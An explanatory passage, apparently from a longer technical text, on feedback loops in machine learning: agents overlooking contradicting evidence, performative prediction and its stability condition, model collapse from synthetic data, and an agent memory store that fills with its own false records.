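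Agents don't reliably use evidence that contradicts an error when it appears by itself. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice errors in time. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

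### Loops that close through retraining

Some loops take weeks or months to close, because a model's outputs affect the data used to train its successor. Researchers call this performative prediction when the predictions change what people do. Suppose a road would have a 20-minute delay with no forecast, and each minute of forecast delay reduces the real delay by *k* minutes because some drivers avoid the road. A forecasting service retrains every day on the previous day's delay. If *k* is 0.5, its forecasts run 0, 20, 10, 15, 12.5 and settle at about 13.3, which matches the real delay. If *k* is 1, they keep alternating between 0 and 20, although a constant forecast of 10 would be correct.

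The loop gain here is −*k*, so retraining settles when *k* is below 1. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the general condition:

ε < γ/β.

In this formula, ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the model and the data. For squared error in the road example, γ and β are equal and ε is *k*. If the condition fails, retraining may not settle. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives an example with no stable model, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0.

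When retraining no longer changes a model, the feedback loop is stable, but the model may still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the worst possible model whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. That model is the best one for the data it produces, but any other model would do better on the data that it produced itself.

Model collapse is the gradual decline of generative models that learn from the outputs of earlier ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it is inevitable if each generation learns only from synthetic data. One symptom is a loss of variety. For example, if each generation fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood to 100 samples from the one before, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each time and falls to 37% of its original value after 100 generations.

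How much errors grow depends on whether the developer replaces old data with synthetic data or adds to it. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a batch of fixed size. If each new synthetic batch replaces the old data, the loop gain is 1, and after 100 generations the variance of the error is 100 times that of the first. If each batch is added to all the earlier ones, the variance stays below 1.65 times the first, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found the same pattern in test error, which grew steadily when data were replaced and levelled off when they accumulated.

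A developer can instead include some fresh real data in every batch. If 10% of each batch is real, the gain is 0.9, and the variance in the averaging example settles at 5.3 times its first value. At 90%, the variance barely rises. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested both shares in image-generation methods on artificial data. The outputs spread progressively away from the true distribution at 10% and stayed stable at 90%. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives thresholds for the weight that new real data must have to prevent collapse, so a small amount may not be enough.

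Accumulation controls noise better than bias. If every round of training also shifts the estimated average by 1, the bias after 100 generations is 100 under replacement and 5.2 under accumulation, where it keeps growing slowly. A bias that every generation shares stays bounded only with a regular supply of real data. With 10% fresh data, it levels off at 10.

The service that adds accepted answers to its own collection is a faster version of this loop, since it changes what the retriever finds without retraining any model. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied an agent that reads from a memory store and adds its own conclusions. The share of false records reached 99%, even though there was no attacker and the agent based each record on what it had read. Marking records helped only if the mark was related to whether the record was true. Checking some of the answers against an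 outside source would therefore help more than labeling them "written by the agent".
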